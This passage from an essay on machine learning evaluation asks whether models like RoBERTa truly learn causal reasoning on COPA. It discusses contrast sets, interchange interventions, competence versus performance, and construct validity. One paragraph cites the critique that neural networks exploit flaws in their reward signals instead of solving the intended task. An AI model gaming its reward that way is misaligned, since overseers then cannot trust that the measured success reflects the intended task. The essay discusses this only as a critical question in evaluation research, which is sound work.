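| Ignores mere rewording | "The man on the ladder began to topple" | Keep falling |
| Respects causal direction | Same premise, but ask for the cause | Switch to climbing |
| Succeeds on new data | A waitress trips with a tray of glasses, and they smash or she fills them | Choose smashing |
| Has a suitable mechanism | Original wording, with the internal state for "balance" copied from the "regained" version | Switch to climbing |

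One question proves little, so a real test would need hundreds of questions for each row.

A model that has learned the task must use the whole question. Without the premise, a reader can't tell whether the man fell or climbed. To test whether a model uses the premise, a researcher could remove it from every COPA question and measure how much the gap between the two answers' scores changes. Srikanth and Rudinger say that using the full input is necessary but not sufficient for real inference. For example, a program could choose the first answer only when the premise has an even number of letters. It would use the premise every time and score about 50%.

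**Small edits.** A model that has learned the task should also use the premise correctly. To check this, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, proposed that the people who make a dataset should edit its test examples slightly, usually so that the right answer changes. A contrast set is a group of such edits around one original example. Formally, it is a sample from

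{ (x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε }

where x is the original, x′ an edited version, y′ its right answer, and d the distance between the two versions. In practice, experts judged what counted as a small edit. A model is consistent on a set only if it gets every version right.

"Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets" presents contrast sets for ten datasets. The table shows four of them. ROPES, which asks readers to apply a passage about causes and effects to a new situation, is the closest to COPA.

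| Dataset | Model | Original questions (%) | Edited questions (%) | Whole set right (%) | People, original and edited (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | BERT | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 | 94.3, 93.9 |
| Claims and viewpoints (PERSPECTRUM) | RoBERTa | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 | 91.5, 90.3 |
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | RoBERTa | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 | not tested |
| Effects in new situations (ROPES) | RoBERTa | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 | 76.0, 73.0 |

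People did almost as well on the edited questions, so bad questions alone don't explain the drops in the models' scores. The consistency figures depend partly on set size, because a larger set is harder to get entirely right. BoolQ has almost five edited questions per set, and if RoBERTa's errors there had been independent, it would have got only about 17% of the sets entirely right. It got 59%, so its errors were concentrated in certain sets.

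COPA's mirrored questions are contrast sets of two, and RoBERTa got both versions right in at least 63% of the pairs. But many mirrored premises are new sentences. Changing a single word, such as "lost" to "regained", would be a stricter test, though a model could still pass by linking "lost" with falling and "regained" with climbing, without understanding balance. The 2020 paper acknowledges that contrast sets can reveal a failure but can't confirm success, because nobody can write every possible edit.

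In his article for The Gradient, Heinzerling proposed measuring inter-prediction agreement, the share of a model's answers that stay the same when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. He took the idea from inter-annotator agreement, which dataset makers report to show that their labellers are consistent. One of his examples is a question-answering model that changed its answer when someone added an irrelevant sentence.

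For COPA, people could write several versions of each premise while others checked that the right answer stayed the same. This would be fairer than the worst-case word swaps that Branco and colleagues used on other tests. It makes sense to use this test together with the small edits that change the right answer. A program that always chooses the first answer would be perfectly consistent across the reworded premises, but it would fail on the small edits. A program that changed its answer whenever any word changed would do well on the edits but badly on the reworded premises.

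**Causal direction.** The ladder question is useful for testing causal direction because both answers fit the scene. Climbing comes before losing one's balance and falling comes after, so the right answer changes from falling to climbing when the question asks for the cause instead of the effect. BCOPA-CE reverses the answer in this way for all 500 test questions. But a model could pass by knowing only the usual order of events, since climbing is more a precondition of losing one's balance than its cause.

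A model that has learned the task should also do well on questions written by people who have never seen COPA. In the transfer experiments on other datasets, RoBERTa usually kept about half of its gain over guessing. But even full success would not prove that a model had learned causal reasoning, because a model that only matches related events can do well when the wrong answers have little to do with the premise.

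### Looking for the mechanism

Causal abstraction examines how a network produces its answers, whereas all of these tests examine only the answers. The researcher writes down a simple algorithm, looks for places in the network that might hold the algorithm's intermediate results, and checks whether changing the values there has the effect that the algorithm predicts.

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain it with a network that adds three numbers. Perhaps it first adds x and y, stores the result at some location L, and then adds z. To find out, give it 1, 2 and 3, but replace the state at L with the state from a run on 4, 5 and 6. If L really holds the first sum, the answer should be

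(4 + 5) + 3 = 12

and not 6. They call this swap an interchange intervention. If the network gives the predicted answer for every pair of inputs, then L both contains the sum and uses it. An ordinary classifier trained to read the sum from L could establish only that the information is there.

They tried this on BERT with an artificial inference task full of words like "every", "some" and "not". BERT got 88.5% right, while an older type of network got 46.3%. For 1,000 examples that BERT answered correctly, they made swaps between every pair, about a million in all, and looked for the largest group in which every swap worked as predicted. BERT followed the intended algorithm on a substantial share of the examples, but not all. At one location in its fourth layer, for example, it represented how the objects of the two sentences were related and used this to answer. Classifiers could read the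 same relation almost everywhere in the network, but swapping it affected BERT's answers in only a few places. An earlier paper, *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (2020), also found only partial matches, on four groups of 37 to 98 examples.

For the ladder question, the algorithm might first determine whether the man is steady and then predict what he is likely to do next. To test this, the researcher would run RoBERTa on "The man lost his balance on the ladder", but replace the internal state suspected of representing steadiness with the one from "The man regained his balance on the ladder". RoBERTa scores each answer separately, so the researcher would make this replacement once for falling and once for climbing. If RoBERTa uses the algorithm, it should now score climbing higher.

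A changed answer alone would not be enough, because copying the *entire* internal state would also change the answer without showing where the model represents steadiness. A better test copies only the state at the chosen location, from a sentence about someone else, such as a waitress who regained her balance. If the model then treats the man as steady but not as carrying a tray, that location probably represents steadiness.

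A suitable mechanism isn't sufficient either. A network could represent steadiness perfectly and still have learned that steady people fall. A more technical problem is that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if the researcher may use an arbitrarily complicated rule to translate between them, as Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. In one experiment, they perfectly matched an algorithm for a language task to networks with random weights, which had learned nothing, so the match apparently came from the translation rule.

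Researchers usually avoid this by allowing only simple, linear translations. But Sutter and colleagues point out that this restriction assumes networks store information in a simple way, which may not always be true. So a successful swap on COPA would be good evidence only if the translation rule were simple and the same procedure failed on an untrained RoBERTa.

### Right answers or the right process

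If a model passed all five tests of its answers but nobody could find the intended algorithm inside it, whether it had learned the task would depend on what we mean by "task".

One view defines a task by its inputs and outputs. Sutter and colleagues write a task as a function T from a set of inputs X to a set of outputs, and treat an algorithm as one possible way of computing it. On this view, a model f has learned the task if

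f(x) = T(x) for every x in X

and how it does so is a separate question. The best argument for this is that a skill rarely has just one correct method. Someone who adds y and z before x can add as well as someone who starts with x and y. The definition also excludes artefacts without mentioning them. A preference for answers containing "a" gives the wrong answer to some COPA questions, so a model that is right about every question can't be relying on it.

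Choosing X is the difficult part. If Clever Hans had only ever faced visible questioners who knew the answers, he would always have been right, and by this definition he would have learned arithmetic. Pfungst showed that he hadn't by widening X to include questioners who were hidden or didn't know the answer. Much of the argument about COPA is also about the choice of X. RoBERTa does well if X is the 500 test questions, but nobody knows how well it does if X is every question about everyday causes.

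The other view requires the right process, and its best argument is a lookup table. Imagine a program that stores the correct answer to every possible COPA question and finds each one by matching the text. It would never make a mistake, for any choice of X, but it seems odd to say that it reasons about causes. (The philosopher Ned Block made a well-known argument of this kind in 1981, about a machine that looks up its side of a conversation.)

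No real model could be such a table. A COPA premise and answer together average about 11 words, and a vocabulary of only 1,000 words gives 10³³ strings of that length. Most are nonsense, but even a tiny fraction of them would vastly outnumber RoBERTa's 355 million parameters. A network that answered correctly across such a range would have to use some general method. For real models, success on a wide enough range of questions is therefore evidence about the process, so the two views differ less in practice than in principle.

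COPA tests a narrow range of questions, so two models can get the same score on its 500 questions by different processes. They may then behave quite differently on the next 500, and knowing which process each model uses is one of the few ways to predict this in advance.

### Performance and competence

A test result can overstate or understate what a system has learned. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, what a system knows, from performance, what it does on a particular occasion. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) gives the example of a student who passes by cheating and another who knows the material but fails from anxiety. It adds that people who study language models nearly always check whether a model succeeded without competence, but seldom whether it failed despite having it.

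Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that failures need as much scrutiny as successes. Babies, for example, apparently drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they know nothing about gravity. Psychologists found that babies stared longer at objects floating without support than at objects resting on a surface, which suggests that they expected things to fall.

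This idea could excuse any failure, since someone can always suppose a hidden competence. Firestone's other example shows how to guard against that. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore tried to teach sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, so the vocal tract couldn't explain the failure. Anyone who blames a failure on an obstacle should remove it and see whether performance improves.

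RoBERTa has passed a test like this. It did much better on BCOPA-CE when Han and Wang changed the training method but not the questions, so its original failure was probably in part a performance failure. Tamborrino and colleagues removed a similar obstacle by reading RoBERTa's word probabilities directly instead of requiring an answer in an unfamiliar format, and it scored 80% without any COPA training. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends allowing for such obstacles in newer models too.

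According to *Just aware enough* (2026), the philosophers Harding and Sharadin proposed in 2024 that a model has a capability if, in suitable conditions, it would reliably succeed when it "tries". The success must also not be a coincidence, which rules out memorising answers and gaming the test. Fine-tuning arguably makes BERT and RoBERTa "try", but it can also teach them the dataset's cues, so a score after fine-tuning can't by itself show whether the success was a coincidence in this sense.

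### Who has to prove what

Heinzerling advised assuming that a high-scoring model has learned nothing useful until someone shows otherwise. He also suggested treating new datasets as "public betas". While a dataset is in beta, researchers would report that a model does well on it but make no claim about the skill it is meant to test. Under that rule, the 2019 papers could have reported RoBERTa's COPA score but not progress in causal reasoning.

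Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, argues that critics often judge machines against a flattering picture of people, a bias he calls anthropofabulation. Critics complain, for example, that neural networks exploit flaws in their reward signals without solving the intended problem. People do this too. Some players of the video game Fallout 4 spent twelve hours building and dismantling copper statues because each one earned a few points. Nobody concludes that these players misunderstood the game, and the usual response is to fix it, as dataset makers fix a dataset. Buckner is also suspicious of words like "genuine" and "real", which let critics raise the standard each time a machine meets it.

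Srikanth and Rudinger make a related point with a thought experiment. A person who had to learn a task from incomplete examples would have to use the artefacts. The same person might learn the task properly from complete examples, even if those contained the artefacts too.

Heinzerling and Buckner disagree less than they seem to, because Heinzerling addresses who should supply the evidence and Buckner addresses how high the standard should be. It is reasonable both to ask researchers who claim a model has a new ability to test it for shortcuts and to give humans the same tests.

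People answered nearly all of the mirrored COPA and BCOPA-CE questions correctly, so expecting RoBERTa to do the same is not a double standard. Buckner's examples come mostly from vision and games, and he deliberately leaves aside language and the difference between cause and correlation. His complaint about double standards is stronger against demands that a model reach its answers by a particular process. People pick the fall in the ladder question without effort, and may well do so from memory. If retrieving a familiar fact doesn't count as causal reasoning in RoBERTa, it shouldn't count in people either.

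### Can COPA show causal reasoning?

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers can't observe traits like intelligence directly. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks. About 78% of the benchmarks came with a definition of the ability being tested, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% of the benchmarks came with any evidence that they measured that ability.

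Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) argue in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that a score at best measures performance on one dataset, and that any further conclusion needs extra assumptions, which researchers should state. To conclude from RoBERTa's 88% score on COPA that it can reason about causes, one has to assume that the questions require such reasoning and that they are a fair sample of the situations where people use it.

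One standard check is whether tests of the same ability agree, and whether they agree less with tests of other abilities. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats these two properties as the core of construct validity. Han and Wang's results allow a rough version of the check. Their four models form six pairs, and COPA and BCOPA-CE agree on which model is better in four of them. DeBERTa ranks above both RoBERTa and ALBERT on COPA but below both on BCOPA-CE. Four models are too few to settle anything, but the disagreement is a reason to doubt that both tests measure causal reasoning. Another reason for doubt is that a program scored 66.8% on COPA just by rating similarity of meaning.

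Bean and colleagues add that in commonsense tests it is hard to separate reasoning from knowledge. They recommend testing the knowledge on its own and adjusting the score. This would not work well for COPA. The ladder question requires knowing that people who lose their balance tend to fall, and anyone who knows that needs hardly any reasoning to answer the question.

Yang, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Review of Causal Reasoning Benchmarks for Large Language Models*, reach a similar verdict. They reviewed 39 datasets and tasks and placed COPA among those on which a good score does not demonstrate causal reasoning. They accept that everyday knowledge is a necessary part of it. But they want tests to go beyond association, the lowest of the three levels into which Judea Pearl divides questions about causes. For the ladder, the levels are:

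- **Association:** How often do people who lose their balance on a ladder fall? This is P(fall | lost balance).
- **Intervention:** If someone shakes the ladder until the man loses his balance, how likely is he to fall? This is P(fall | do(lose balance)).
- **Counterfactual:** The man lost his balance and fell. Would he have fallen if he had kept it? This is the probability of a fall in an imagined case, given what happened in the real one.

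For a familiar event like losing one's balance, all three levels point to the same answer, because it usually precedes a fall, usually produces one, and is usually what made the difference. A model may therefore be able to answer COPA's questions about what happened "as a result" without understanding interventions, even though the questions are about interventions. This overlap between the levels may be why researchers classify such tests differently. Yang and colleagues group COPA with e-CARE, a later dataset in the same format, while *RAudit* (2026) classifies e-CARE as covering both association and intervention.

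Telling the levels apart requires questions whose answers differ from one level to another. People often shout as they fall off a ladder, so a shout is a good sign of a fall, but shouting doesn't make anyone fall. A question could say that a man on a ladder shouted to test the echo, and ask whether he fell off or a neighbour looked up as a result. A model that had learned only that shouts go with falls would tend to choose the fall. For a counterfactual, the story could add that the man lost his balance just as the rung snapped, so he would probably have fallen even if he had kept his balance.

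Yang and colleagues also blame the multiple-choice format, because it forces a model to pick a cause even when there is none. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* partly addresses this with a version of its test in which one to four answers may be right. But the shouting question would separate association from intervention even though, like any COPA question, it has only two answers. COPA's main limitation is that its creators chose events whose causes are also the things that usually accompany them.
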